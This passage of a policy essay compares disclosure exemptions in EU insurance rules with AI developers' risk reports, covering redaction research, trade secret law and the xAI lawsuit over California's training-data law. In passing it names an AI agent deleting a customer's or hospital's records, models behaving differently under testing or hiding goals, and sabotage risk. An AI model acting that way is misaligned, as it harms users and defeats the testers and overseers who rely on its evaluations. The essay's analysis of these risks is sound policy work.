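One result is that firms gain by exaggerating the cost of publishing. Suppose the true cost is 10 and a firm persuades buyers that it is 30. Buyers will then pay 30 for what the firm sells even if it publishes nothing, so publishing is worth the true cost of 10 only if its quality is above 40. A firm of quality 35 therefore withholds its report, though it would have published if buyers had known the true cost. This is a decent argument for requiring an insurer to show a supervisor its evidence of competitive harm before it withholds anything.

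A supervisor who checked only whether competitors would gain from the information could find every application honest, and the withheld information would still be mostly bad news. In the model, disclosure costs every firm the same amount, so every firm could truthfully cite that cost as a reason to withhold. The better firms disclose anyway because they have good news to report, so only the worse ones cite the cost.

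The model also assumes that readers know the firm has the information. If readers don't know whether an AI developer ran a certain test, its silence may mean only that it didn't. A marked redaction, unlike a silent omission, removes that doubt, which is one more reason to insist on marking redactions. The model is also about information that ranks firms from bad to good, such as test results. A training recipe mostly doesn't rank firms this way, so readers can't conclude much about an AI model's safety just because its developer keeps the recipe secret.

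### Evidence from redacted American contracts

The research on redaction is about American listed companies, so it doesn't directly show how insurers use the competitive ground. These companies have to file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where investors can read them. The SEC lets a company redact a passage if publication would cause competitive harm and the passage isn't material to investors (Bao, Kim and Su, *Do firms redact information from material contracts to conceal bad news?*, 2022).

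Until April 2019, a company had to apply to the SEC before redacting a passage, submitting the full text, its legal grounds, and an explanation of why investors didn't need the passage. The SEC usually agreed, according to *Do firms follow the SEC's confidential treatment protocols?* (Saavedra, 2023). Since then, companies have decided for themselves what to redact, though they still have to mark each redaction. The change moved American companies from a system similar to the insurers' to one similar to California's for AI developers.

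Some of the evidence is consistent with companies redacting honestly, to protect themselves from rivals. Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, found that companies in competitive industries were more likely to redact. Companies making losses were also more likely to redact, but this is ambiguous, since a weak company may have more to fear from rivals or more to hide. Saavedra also cites work by Heinle and colleagues, who found that companies that redact compulsory filings tend to volunteer more information elsewhere, which a company trying to keep investors uninformed would be unlikely to do.

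But the information companies redacted did seem to matter to investors. Verrecchia and Weber examined the part of the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for a share that covers the risk of trading with somebody better informed. That part was larger when companies redacted, and fewer shares changed hands. This is hard to reconcile with a system that permits companies to redact only information investors don't need.

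Dishonest redaction is hard to test for because researchers can't read the redacted text. Bao and colleagues instead looked at short sellers, investors who bet that a share price will fall and who often know much of the bad news that managers know. The researchers estimated how much short selling a company attracted beyond what other factors could explain, and treated the excess as a sign of hidden bad news. They first checked that when this measure was high, share returns were worse afterwards and insiders bought less of their own company's stock.

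According to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, companies with more of this unexplained short selling filed more redaction requests in the following quarter, even after accounting for how much competition they faced. The link was stronger when a company faced less risk of being sued, when its chief executive held more equity incentives, and when institutional investors monitored it less closely.

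Their most useful finding comes from splitting the requests. Companies that redacted while the measure was high went on to do worse, in their accounts and on the stock market. Companies that redacted while it was low went on to do better, as one would expect of firms protecting something valuable. Both groups had given the same reason. (The professors also mention Tesla, which made almost 3,000 redactions over two quarters of 2017 in which it lost $955 million. As evidence this is weak, because a carmaker growing that fast could have had plenty of real secrets in its contracts.)

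In *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022) start from the observation that the SEC's two conditions are hard to meet together, since information a rival could profit from would seem to matter to investors too. They found that share prices took longer to absorb information, and insiders traded more, after a company filed a redacted contract than after it filed an unredacted one.

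The same study covers the period after April 2019, when companies no longer had to ask the SEC before redacting. Companies redacted more often and the insider trading became more pronounced, though prices didn't adjust any more slowly. This bears on whether having to ask a supervisor restrains insurers. The SEC had approved most requests, yet companies redacted less when they had to make one. They may have been reluctant to show a regulator a weak case. They may also have disliked the paperwork, in which case some of the extra redactions since 2019 are proper.

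Saavedra found the most widespread withholding, in almost 73% of the loan contracts he collected by hand. He counted a contract as withholding information if the borrower had asked the SEC for confidentiality, or if the contract referred to fees set out in a separate letter that the borrower hadn't filed. Borrowers had asked the SEC in less than 1% of the contracts. He obtained seven of the unfiled letters and estimated from them that the fees cost borrowers about 1.11% of the loan a year, on top of an average visible margin of 2.80%.

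Seven letters is a small basis for an estimate, and Saavedra chose loans with limits on the borrower's capital spending partly to improve his chances of finding something. He also acknowledges that some companies may have split their contracts cleverly without breaking a rule. His evidence on motive is more relevant here. The pattern suggested to him that lenders wanted the fees hidden so that their other customers, the borrowers, couldn't compare terms. An insurer that withheld its prices to stop customers from comparing them would have no case under the competition ground, however much money was at stake, because no competitor would be gaining.

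These researchers all measured what investors lost, but not whether rivals would have taken any business, so the central prediction behind the ground remains untested. Their findings do support the suspicion raised by the cost model that companies also use a ground meant for valuable secrets to withhold bad news.

### What AI developers keep from their rivals

In March 2023, OpenAI gave the best-known competitive reason for withholding information about an AI model. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes GPT-4 as a Transformer (the standard design for language models) trained on public and licensed data to predict text, then adjusted with human feedback. The report gives no further details of the model's size, hardware, training computation, dataset construction or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

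OpenAI gave two reasons, competition and safety, for withholding a single list of details, so readers had to guess which reason applied to which item. Rivals would presumably have liked to know the training method, but it is less clear how naming the hardware would have endangered the public. An insurer's supervisor could ask about each item in turn. OpenAI did say it planned to share technical details with more third parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

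In the report, OpenAI described how GPT-4 performed and where it failed, but withheld information about how it had made the model. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, credits the report with setting a precedent by presenting test scores, safety disclosures and limitations together.

Large developers still mostly work this way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The average score fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) warns that the drop needs careful reading because the criteria had changed. Only nine questions stayed exactly the same, and the mix of companies was different too. Still, scores fell for seven of the nine companies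 included in both years.

The scores by topic are more informative here than the totals. The table gives the share of questions on each topic that a company answered adequately.

| | Training compute | Properties of the data | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| **OpenAI** | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| **Google** | 11% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| **xAI** | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
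| **Writer** | 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| **IBM** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions the same way, saying that the information was proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It doesn't explain what advantage a rival would gain from each item, and the 27 items are unlikely to matter equally.

Google argued that the number of operations used in training, together with the model's size, its architecture and a summary of its data, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". This argument has some merit. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains that researchers can estimate the computation used to train a model from the size of its dataset, and can relate computation to expected performance. A rival could therefore learn more from several numbers together than from each one alone.

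Google's argument is much stronger for withholding exact figures than rough ones. Epoch, a research group, already publishes estimates of how much computation went into many models, and a rival that trains its own frontier models can presumably estimate at least as well. If Google gave the figure to the nearest power of ten, a well-informed competitor would probably gain little.

IBM and Writer both answered every question about compute, and IBM even published the cost of its Granite 3 8B model, about $10 million, with a breakdown. This is compatible with the competitive ground for withholding, because both companies probably gain more from disclosure than OpenAI would and lose less by it. They sell mainly to businesses, which have reasons to ask how a model was made, and an 8-billion-parameter model is far from the frontier. Wan and colleagues note that the makers of the models thought to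 use the most computation reveal the least about it, as one would expect if the harm from disclosure rises with the size of the investment.

Developers could also withhold information for other reasons. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to say little about their training data. They also suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to legal claims. A developer worried about a lawsuit could truthfully add that its rivals would like to see the data too. Nobody has studied AI developers the way Bao and colleagues studied listed companies, so there is no good estimate of how often this happens.

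### Whether safety can be reported without methods

Customers can learn a lot about an insurer's safety from its solvency ratio, which reveals almost nothing to rivals about how the insurer prices policies. This makes the ratio convenient for insurance regulation, since insurers can publish the figures that matter most and still protect their business.

For an AI model, the information that would help a competitor may overlap with the information needed to assess risk. Knowing how much computation a developer used helps a rival plan its own next model. It also helps a risk assessor, because a large increase over the previous model is a reason to expect new abilities and to distrust old tests. The same is true of training methods. Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 makes too many mistakes to hide a goal depends on the company's statement that it had not trained the model extensively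 for reliability. To test that argument, a reader needs to know how Anthropic trained the model, which is also what a competitor would most like to know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, and adds that low transparency makes these systems harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study.

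A developer can report results and safeguards without revealing its methods. It can publish how often a model helped with a dangerous request and how often a filter caught the attempt, and a competitor who reads those rates still won't know how to build the model. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on compute but fairly well on risks and mitigations, so developers can evidently disclose risks and mitigations without disclosing compute.

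This reply is right about much of what belongs in a risk report, and it removes a common excuse for withholding poor results. If a developer publishes a poor result and customers move to a safer rival, the rival has gained a significant advantage but not an undue one, as with the insurer at 110%. But the EU code does not include the word "undue", so its wording would support a developer that called an embarrassing result "sensitive commercial information".

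*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* argues that openness about how developers collect training data, and about their exclusive contracts for it, could encourage healthy competition and help new companies enter the market. An established developer would call the same result harm from competitors. At present, the developer decides whether the newcomers' gain is fair.

The reply fails because test results aren't enough on their own. A model may do well on a test because its training data included the same questions. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a good score reflects ability or memory. A safety test may have the same weakness if the developer trained the model on similar scenarios. Developers guard their training data closely, but they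 could measure the overlap and publish it as a percentage, and competitors would learn very little from it.

Competition is a poor explanation for some of the other gaps. Of the 13 companies, only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. A rival that copied a developer's test questions would mostly end up testing its own models better, and wouldn't learn from them how the developer trains its models. A developer might have other reasons to withhold the questions, such as the risk that a model could later be trained on them, but then it should give those reasons.

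When a safety argument depends on facts about training, a developer can often publish those facts and keep the technique secret. Anthropic's statement about reliability training, for example, doesn't explain how such training works. A developer could similarly state whether it had rewarded a model for appearing harmless to its testers, or give a range for the computation it used. Competitors would learn something from these disclosures, but much less than from the full method, and readers could use them to assess the safety argument.

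The reader would still have to believe the developer. An insurer that uses its own capital model can disclose the method only in outline because the supervisor must approve the model before the insurer may use it, and this approval lets customers rely on the solvency ratio to some extent. AI developers have so far arranged outside review only occasionally. METR's assessment of the redactions in the Sabotage Risk Report suggests that Anthropic had kept its commercial secrets and its safety case mostly separate there, but readers know this only because Anthropic gave METR access.

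## Trade secrets

Competitive harm depends on what rivals would do with a piece of information. A firm that claims a trade secret has to show something else, namely what kind of information it holds and how it has guarded it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, sets three conditions, and information must meet all of them:

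1. It is secret, in that people who normally deal with such information don't generally know it and can't readily get it.
2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

A combination of facts can meet the first condition even when outsiders know some of them, because information is secret if outsiders don't know it "as a body". Google's argument that several training figures together could reveal its approach fits this wording well. However, the argument justifies withholding only enough of the figures to keep the combination secret.

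Under the second condition, the information must be valuable because it is secret. A popular model's name is worth a lot to its developer, but not because of secrecy. To meet the third condition, a firm would normally point to restricted access and confidentiality agreements.

American trade secret law comes from several federal and state sources. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) reduces them to two requirements. The information must be secret in fact, which includes being guarded, and it must have independent economic value because it is secret. An older definition still matters because the leading court case used it. It covers information that gives a business "an opportunity to obtain an advantage over competitors" who lack it.

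Trade secret law gives limited protection. Under the directive, anyone may discover the same information independently, or work it out by testing a product they have lawfully obtained, unless a contract forbids it. Publication ends the protection permanently. AI developers still rely on trade secrets because they often have no other intellectual property protection. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) come from a mathematical process and so lack the human author that copyright requires. Patents don't cover abstract ideas, such as a description of a new model architecture, and much progress in AI comes from better data and know-how that nobody could define in a patent application.

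### Where the two tests disagree

Suppose a small insurer has a way of sorting claims that saves it €20,000 a year, and only its claims staff know how it works. The method is a trade secret, but a rival that copied it would save only about the same amount, which is hardly a significant advantage.

Suppose a motor insurer keeps twenty years of crash rates in a folder that every contractor can open, and has never asked anyone to keep them confidential. No rival has looked at the rates, and publishing them would give competitors a significant and undue advantage. They still aren't a trade secret, because the insurer took no reasonable steps to protect them.

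Under Article 53 of Solvency II, which doesn't mention trade secrets, the second insurer could withhold its rates and the first would have to publish its method, if the report called for either. California's SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, so a developer in the first insurer's position could withhold its information, while one in the second's would have to publish. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to guard more of their information, because guarding it is part of what makes it eligible for redaction.

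The Trade Secrets Directive gives firms remedies against people who steal or leak their secrets, but it leaves in place any law that requires a firm to disclose information, "including trade secrets", for reasons of public interest. A European firm can therefore omit a required item as a trade secret only if the law that requires the disclosure allows the omission.

### Hard cases from AI reports

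A training recipe clearly qualifies as a trade secret because a rival could copy it, the developer guards it closely, and testing the finished model will not reveal all of it.

A method for filtering training data is a more mixed case. Suppose a developer uses an unusually cheap and accurate program to find papers on making viruses and remove them from its training data. The program could well be a trade secret. The developer has a much weaker claim to secrecy over the fact that it removed the papers, because, as Hattingh points out, a company can usually disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. Readers also need that fact most. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that favours disclosure, argues that removing dangerous training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and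 that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done it unless the developer discloses it.

Whether a compute figure is a trade secret depends on how precise it is. The exact number may be secret, but rivals can readily get the order of magnitude where Epoch has already published an estimate.

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, includes "knowledge of what does not work" among the things that could be trade secrets. This makes a failed safety test hard to classify, because the phrase can describe two different facts. The first is that a technique failed. A developer might spend four months training a model to refuse questions about weapons and find that the technique doesn't work, and a competitor who learned this would save four months. The second is that a product is flawed. The developer might find that the model it sells answers 12% of such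 questions, which wouldn't help a competitor build anything.

A dangerous capability can also be a trade secret, at least for a while. If rivals learn that an unreleased model can find unknown flaws in software, they know the ability is within reach and worth pursuing. Once the model is on sale, anyone can test it, and an ability that customers can quickly discover isn't secret. But a filter that blocks requests for software flaws also stops outsiders from seeing what the underlying model can do, so the capability may stay secret long after release.

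Incidents are usually the weakest candidates for trade secret protection. If a model deletes a customer's database, the customer knows and may be free to tell others. An incident inside the company is easier to keep secret. A full account of it could reveal valuable details of how the company's systems work, but the fact that it happened would rarely be worth anything to a rival.

### Commercial value and embarrassment

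A developer could still argue that the 12% figure has commercial value because it is secret, since customers might leave if they knew it. The directive gives this argument some support. According to one of its recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a European law), information has commercial value where, for example, its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's "business or financial interests". On its own, that wording could cover almost any bad news. Companies have also tried broad claims before. Hattingh mentions trade secrecy claims over cigarette ingredients, fracking chemicals and listed companies' staff diversity figures.

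But the argument is weak. The same recital requires a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and it is hard to see a legitimate interest in hiding a danger from the people exposed to it. The older American definition helps the developer even less, because it ties the information's value to an advantage over competitors who don't have it.

One way to separate the two kinds of value is to imagine that every rival learns the fact and no customer does. A developer would lose a great deal if its training recipe got out this way, but almost nothing if its 12% figure did. So the money at stake in the 12% figure comes from customers' ignorance, which trade secret law has no obvious reason to protect.

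A detailed test report might show that a model fails on chemistry but not on biology, and also reveal which training method made the difference. Competitors could use that method, so the developer would have grounds for withholding it, but not the test results.

### Safety data as property

Some safety data has value to rivals, as the U.S. Supreme Court found in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million producing health, safety and environmental data on its pesticides. It gave the data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register the pesticides, which it couldn't sell otherwise. Under a law that Congress amended in 1978, the agency could use one company's data to assess another's application, and could disclose safety data to the public. Monsanto argued that both practices took its property without compensation, which the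 Fifth Amendment to the Constitution forbids.

The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, and that safety data can be a trade secret. But it held that whether the government had taken anything depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over. That gave different answers for three periods:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Would use or disclosure be a taking? |
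|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data designated as trade secrets | Possibly, if Monsanto wasn't adequately compensated |
| After 30 September 1978 | Public access to most safety data | No |

For the last period, the Court reasoned that a company cannot complain if it knew the conditions when it submitted data in return for the right to sell its product. Monsanto could have sold its pesticides abroad instead. For the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was to claim compensation. The judges found "no constitutional infirmity" in the law and lifted a lower court's order that had stopped the EPA from applying it, although Hattingh describes the Court as striking down part of the law.

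The lower court had also thought that the public gained nothing from the data, since the EPA had already judged each pesticide safe and approved its label. The Supreme Court left that question to Congress, but added that disclosure lets the public check the agency's decisions and lets people assess risks specific to their own use of a product. This argument for disclosure is stronger for frontier AI, because in California no agency approves a model before release.

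Monsanto's data was valuable for a reason that doesn't apply well to AI. The Court said the data's economic value lay in the competitive advantage of exclusive access. A rival could use the data to register a similar pesticide without repeating years of research. The Californian and Illinois laws don't require developers to have a licence to release a model, so a rival has no application to support with someone else's results. Results for one model are also weak evidence about another. Knowing a clever testing method might save a competitor money, but knowing a particular model's score mostly wouldn't.

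### What AI developers could reasonably expect

If a court applied *Monsanto* to a law that required developers to publish safety findings, much would depend on what the developers had expected when they invested. The majority in *Monsanto* reasoned that a closely regulated industry couldn't count on secrecy before 1972. Justice O'Connor, dissenting in part, objected that by this logic Monsanto had no more reason to expect secrecy after 1972, since regulation hadn't loosened. A frontier developer could borrow her point and add that its own industry had hardly any regulation when it started, so it had better reason than a pesticide maker to expect secrecy. Hattingh draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that nobody in so new a field can reasonably assume that regulation won't follow.

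Courts have sometimes found an expectation of secrecy without any promise. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. According to Hattingh, the court inferred the expectation from a long tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. Musser reports that the two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law failed. One thought that publishing a trade secret destroys it completely and is therefore automatically a taking. The other applied the usual balancing test, in which a court weighs the economic loss, the owner's expectations and the character of the government's action.

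Lawmakers can reduce this danger. Musser suggests that they avoid promising secrecy and set up a way for companies to claim compensation, which the pesticide law had and the tobacco law lacked. Some legal scholars doubt that not promising secrecy is enough, because they think a government can't make companies give up property as a condition of getting a licence.

Hattingh worries that the American state laws on frontier AI do the reverse. These laws let developers redact trade secrets however serious the danger, which may create the expectation that would make a stricter law expensive later. The comparison with Monsanto's middle period is inexact because SB 53 lets a developer leave text out of its own document, whereas the EPA had promised to guard data it held. But the tobacco case suggests that a court might not need an explicit promise.

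### xAI's suit over training data

The first big trade-secret test for AI concerns AB 2013, a California law in force since 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the summary must address twelve topics, including who owns the data, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected it. The law covers models released since January 2022 and, unlike SB 53, has no exception for trade secrets.

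xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's Attorney General on 29 December 2025. Its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", it argued in the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It made three constitutional claims: that California was taking its trade secrets, that the law compelled it to speak, and that the law was too vague to follow.

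Hattingh divides the trade secrets claim into two versions. The bolder version is that the law takes xAI's property outright, as if the state had built a road across its land. Hattingh knows of no company that has won a trade secret case on this argument, although one judge in the tobacco case accepted something close to it. The more conventional version is that the law reduces the value of the secrets so much that it amounts to a taking under the balancing test.

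Both versions of the argument work only if the law would expose a secret. xAI may well have valuable methods for choosing and combining data, but the law requires only a general description, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published theirs. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it difficult to find that the company was likely to win.

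The ruling is preliminary and doesn't settle whether a state could demand details that really are trade secrets. It does show that a company asking a court to protect a secret has to explain how disclosure would expose it, whereas a developer redacting a report under SB 53 only has to describe the redaction as far as the concerns behind it allow.

### Compelled speech

xAI's claim about speech could matter more for risk reports than its claim about property, because it doesn't depend on the information being secret. American courts are fairly lenient towards laws that make businesses state plain facts about what they sell, under a test from a Supreme Court case called *Zauderer*. They are stricter when the required statement is controversial. In an article on the doctrine, Lawfare notes that in 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media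 companies report on how they moderate certain kinds of content.

xAI wants the strictest standard. The National Law Review explains its reasoning: the legislature hoped that AB 2013 would help people identify and mitigate biases in AI, and so, in xAI's view, the state is taking sides on a contested matter. California replied that facts which help consumers choose between products are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). If xAI wins on the strict standard, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, whether or not it concerns AI.

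California has the stronger argument for most of what AB 2013 requires. Whether a dataset contains copyrighted books is a fact, even if people disagree about whether it should. A risk report is more open to objection because it can contain judgements as well as facts. "The model answered 12% of the questions" is a fact, and so is an insurer's solvency ratio once the rules fix the formula. But "the risk of sabotage is very low" is a judgement on which experts disagree, and a developer could object to a law that made it publish one. Lawmakers could avoid this objection by requiring the test results and leaving the judgement to the developer.

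xAI appealed to the same Ninth Circuit that blocked the social media law. In its opening brief in May it called Judge Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California answered on 15 July, and on 22 July outside groups filed briefs, including one described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that supports the law. The court had not ruled by then, and CAIDP expected an opinion later in 2026. AB 2013 stays in force in the meantime.

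### Exceptions for the public interest

Most public-interest exceptions in trade secret law protect the person who discloses and don't oblige the company to publish anything. Suppose an employee sends a newspaper the 12% figure after her employer has redacted it. Under the EU directive, a court must dismiss the employer's claim if she acted to protect the general public interest by revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity.

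Having a dangerous model isn't in itself wrongdoing, so the employee would be safer if her employer had also falsely told the public that the model refuses such questions. She might instead rely on a broader exception for protecting a "legitimate interest" that European or national law recognises. Public safety seems likely to qualify, but the directive doesn't settle whether it does.

The US federal exception is narrower. Martinez, in an article on SB 53 for the American University Business Law Review, describes an immunity for people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity wouldn't cover sending the secret to a newspaper. The employee could take the figure to California's Attorney General if it contradicted her employer's published claims, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading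 statements about catastrophic risk. If the report had omitted the subject, she might have no violation to report.

Some disclosure laws also limit what the company itself can withhold. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* allowed the public to see the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of any test on a registered pesticide. It kept manufacturing processes confidential unless the EPA found disclosure necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It also barred the agency from giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent, a restriction that cannot work for a report on a public website. Hattingh gives other examples, including a California statute that removes certain health and safety data from trade secret protection.

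Hattingh proposes a similar limit for frontier AI. A developer couldn't redact a trade secret if the public needed the information to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It could still redact the passage on another ground, such as public safety. Under this rule, the developer would have to publish the 12%, but it could probably keep its data-filtering program secret if it said what the program removes and how much gets through.

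The word "needed" is the weak point, because a developer that wanted to withhold the figure could claim that the statement "some harmful answers remain" informs the public well enough. Hattingh therefore also wants developers to submit their redactions to the state's Attorney General, who could contest them after hearing the developer's side.

### How much of a risk report the concept can cover

The legal definition of a trade secret is the same for an insurer and an AI developer, but it covers more of the material in a developer's report. An insurer's most valuable secrets, such as its pricing formulas and claims records, mostly fall outside the fixed headings of the SFCR. The closest thing to an exception is an insurer's own capital model, which the insurer can describe in outline.

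The pesticide law's division between tests and manufacturing processes would work for much of an AI report. Test results and failure rates would be public, and training methods would stay secret. The division works better for pesticides because a model, unlike a chemical, may behave differently when it is being tested. When a developer's safety argument rests partly on how it trained the model, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4.6, some of the safety evidence is information that trade secret law protects best.

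## Secrecy promised to customers and business partners

The second ground in Solvency II Article 53 covers information that an insurer must keep secret for someone else, whereas a firm that withholds a trade secret is usually protecting its own information. In EIOPA's copy of the article, the duty can come from obligations to policyholders or from "other counterparty relationships", which would include those with reinsurers, banks and suppliers.

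The reinsurer in the storm contract might want the terms kept secret because it sells similar protection to many insurers. If one of them published its terms, the others could ask for the same.

A figure can also identify a customer that the report never names. Suppose an insurer covers one airline and a few flying clubs, and everyone in the market knows it. If it reports that its aviation claims rose from €2 million to €60 million in a year, readers will know roughly what the airline claimed. The insurer could avoid this by publishing a single total for aviation and marine claims, so its promise to the airline justifies giving less detail but not leaving aviation claims out of the report.

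The article doesn't specify the source of the duty of secrecy. A health insurer must keep medical records confidential regardless of its contracts. The limit of the storm protection, however, is secret only because two companies agreed to keep it secret.

### Exemptions that insurers write for themselves

An insurer that does not want to publish a figure can propose a secrecy clause to its business partner, who will often have no reason to refuse. The clause creates a real duty of secrecy, which is all the insurer has to show its supervisor to withhold the figure on this ground.

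EIOPA's guidelines on reporting, published in its *Final Report on public consultation No. 14/047* (2015), set out what supervisors should expect of insurers. Under Guideline 32, insurers should not agree by contract to keep secret anything that the SFCR must contain.

The draft guideline apparently depended on why an insurer had signed a secrecy agreement. The accounting firm Deloitte objected that it might be difficult to establish this motive. It suggested limiting the guideline to agreements signed for the "sole purpose" of avoiding disclosure, which would surely have made the motive even harder to prove. EIOPA replied that the guideline was important and that it had redrafted the text. The final version doesn't mention motive.

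Read literally, the final text leaves little of the second ground. An insurer needs permission to withhold only information that the SFCR must contain, and it should never promise secrecy about that information. The ground would then cover only duties imposed by law and promises that predate the guidelines, which have applied since January 2016.

In February 2018 somebody pointed out this contradiction and asked EIOPA to delete the guideline. The question, published with its answer as EIOPA's *Q&A 1481*, makes two arguments. The first is that the directive expressly allows insurers to withhold information because of secrecy commitments. This is a good argument, because a guideline can't remove a permission that the directive grants. The second is that data protection laws, based on freedom of contract, always protect an agreement between business partners unless it breaks the criminal law.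 This is too broad, because European data protection law protects information about people, and the limit of a reinsurance contract isn't information about a person.

EIOPA answered that the guideline aims to stop insurers from agreeing to secrecy clauses "ex-ante and deliberately" to avoid disclosure. It added that any omission still needs the supervisor's permission, and that the guideline doesn't impede an insurer's right to withhold information.

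The answer removes the contradiction by making the insurer's motive matter again, though Deloitte had warned that motive would be difficult to prove. An insurer would pass this test if its reinsurer puts a secrecy clause in every contract. In practice, an insurer that asked for the clause itself would also pass if it could give a reason other than avoiding disclosure. Even proof of a bad motive might not change the result, because the insurer would still have a duty of secrecy. The supervisor could probably do little more than criticise the insurer for signing and press it to drop the clause at renewal.

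### The end of Guideline 32

EIOPA is deleting the guideline, effective 30 January 2027, on the grounds that Article 53(1) of Solvency II and Article 299 of the delegated regulation are already clear enough about withholding (EIOPA, *Proposal for revised Guidelines on reporting and public disclosure*, 2025).

That reason is weak. Article 53(1) describes when an insurer may withhold information, and Article 299 describes when that permission ends. Neither covers which promises an insurer should make, which was the only subject of Guideline 32. EIOPA is also deleting Guideline 31, which required an insurer's written disclosure policy to identify the specific information it intended to withhold.

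EIOPA's *Final Report on revised Guidelines on reporting and public disclosure* (2026) states that the changes are not meant to reduce what supervisors expect. A supervisor could therefore still object to a secrecy clause in 2027, but would have no guideline to cite.

The 2027 ban on withholding the description of an insurer's risk profile may remove the storm insurer's excuse anyway. The new SFCR layout, which EIOPA's report follows, puts risk-mitigation techniques under their own heading, D.6, in the chapter on capital management and risk profile. If supervisors apply the ban to the whole chapter, a promise to a reinsurer will no longer justify leaving out how the protection works. The insurer's motive for signing would then make no difference, so Parliament and the Council would have dealt with part of the problem more firmly than Guideline 32 did.

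### The partners of an AI developer

AI developers also promise secrecy. Anthropic says in the introduction to its policy that it expects to redact sensitive details about, among other things, "organizations with whom we work". Those organisations could want secrecy for quite different reasons.

Data suppliers are the most familiar case. In her article on SB 53, Martinez cites OpenAI's 2023 agreement to train on Associated Press news content and notes that such deals typically come with non-disclosure agreements. A supplier may want to hide its price from its other customers, as the reinsurer does. Someone assessing the model's risks rarely needs the price or the supplier's name. But they might need to know that a licensed dataset contained detailed laboratory methods for growing viruses, and the developer could disclose that without identifying the supplier.

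Secrecy agreements with outside testers can protect either the developer or the tester. Martinez reports that members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, outside experts who look for faults in its models, will probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements. These agreements bind the testers for OpenAI's benefit, and OpenAI could release them at any time, so it couldn't cite the agreements as a reason for its own silence. A tester might also lend a developer its test questions on condition that they stay secret. That condition is easier to defend, because published questions could end up in a model's training data. But it covers only the questions, so the developer could still publish the score.

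A cloud provider might make a developer promise not to describe how the provider guards its data centres. The provider has good reason to ask, since it has other customers to protect. Readers of a risk report want to know whether someone could steal the model, and the developer could still tell them which security standard the data centres meet, or at least whether an outside auditor has checked them.

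Secrecy is harder to handle when the customer is a government. A defence ministry might buy a version of a model that refuses fewer requests, under a contract that keeps the whole arrangement secret. The existence of a less restricted version matters to anyone assessing the developer's risks, but even a one-line summary would breach the contract. A government may instead impose secrecy by law, and Anthropic's "legal compliance" label covers both kinds of secrecy.

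Developers may also promise secrecy to the victims of incidents. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records. The hospital has good reason to want anonymity, and the developer can provide it by reporting what the model did and calling the victim "a hospital". But if the developer pays compensation under a settlement that forbids both sides to mention the incident at all, the hospital gains little beyond anonymity, while the developer's report looks better because it omits the incident. Of all these cases, this one is the closest to an exemption that the firm has written for itself.

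### Other companies' secrets under SB 53

California's SB 53 allows redactions to protect "the frontier developer's trade secrets", but this wording doesn't cover a supplier's. Martinez argues that developers may therefore break their non-disclosure agreements if they redact too little, and that the state may penalise them if they redact too much.

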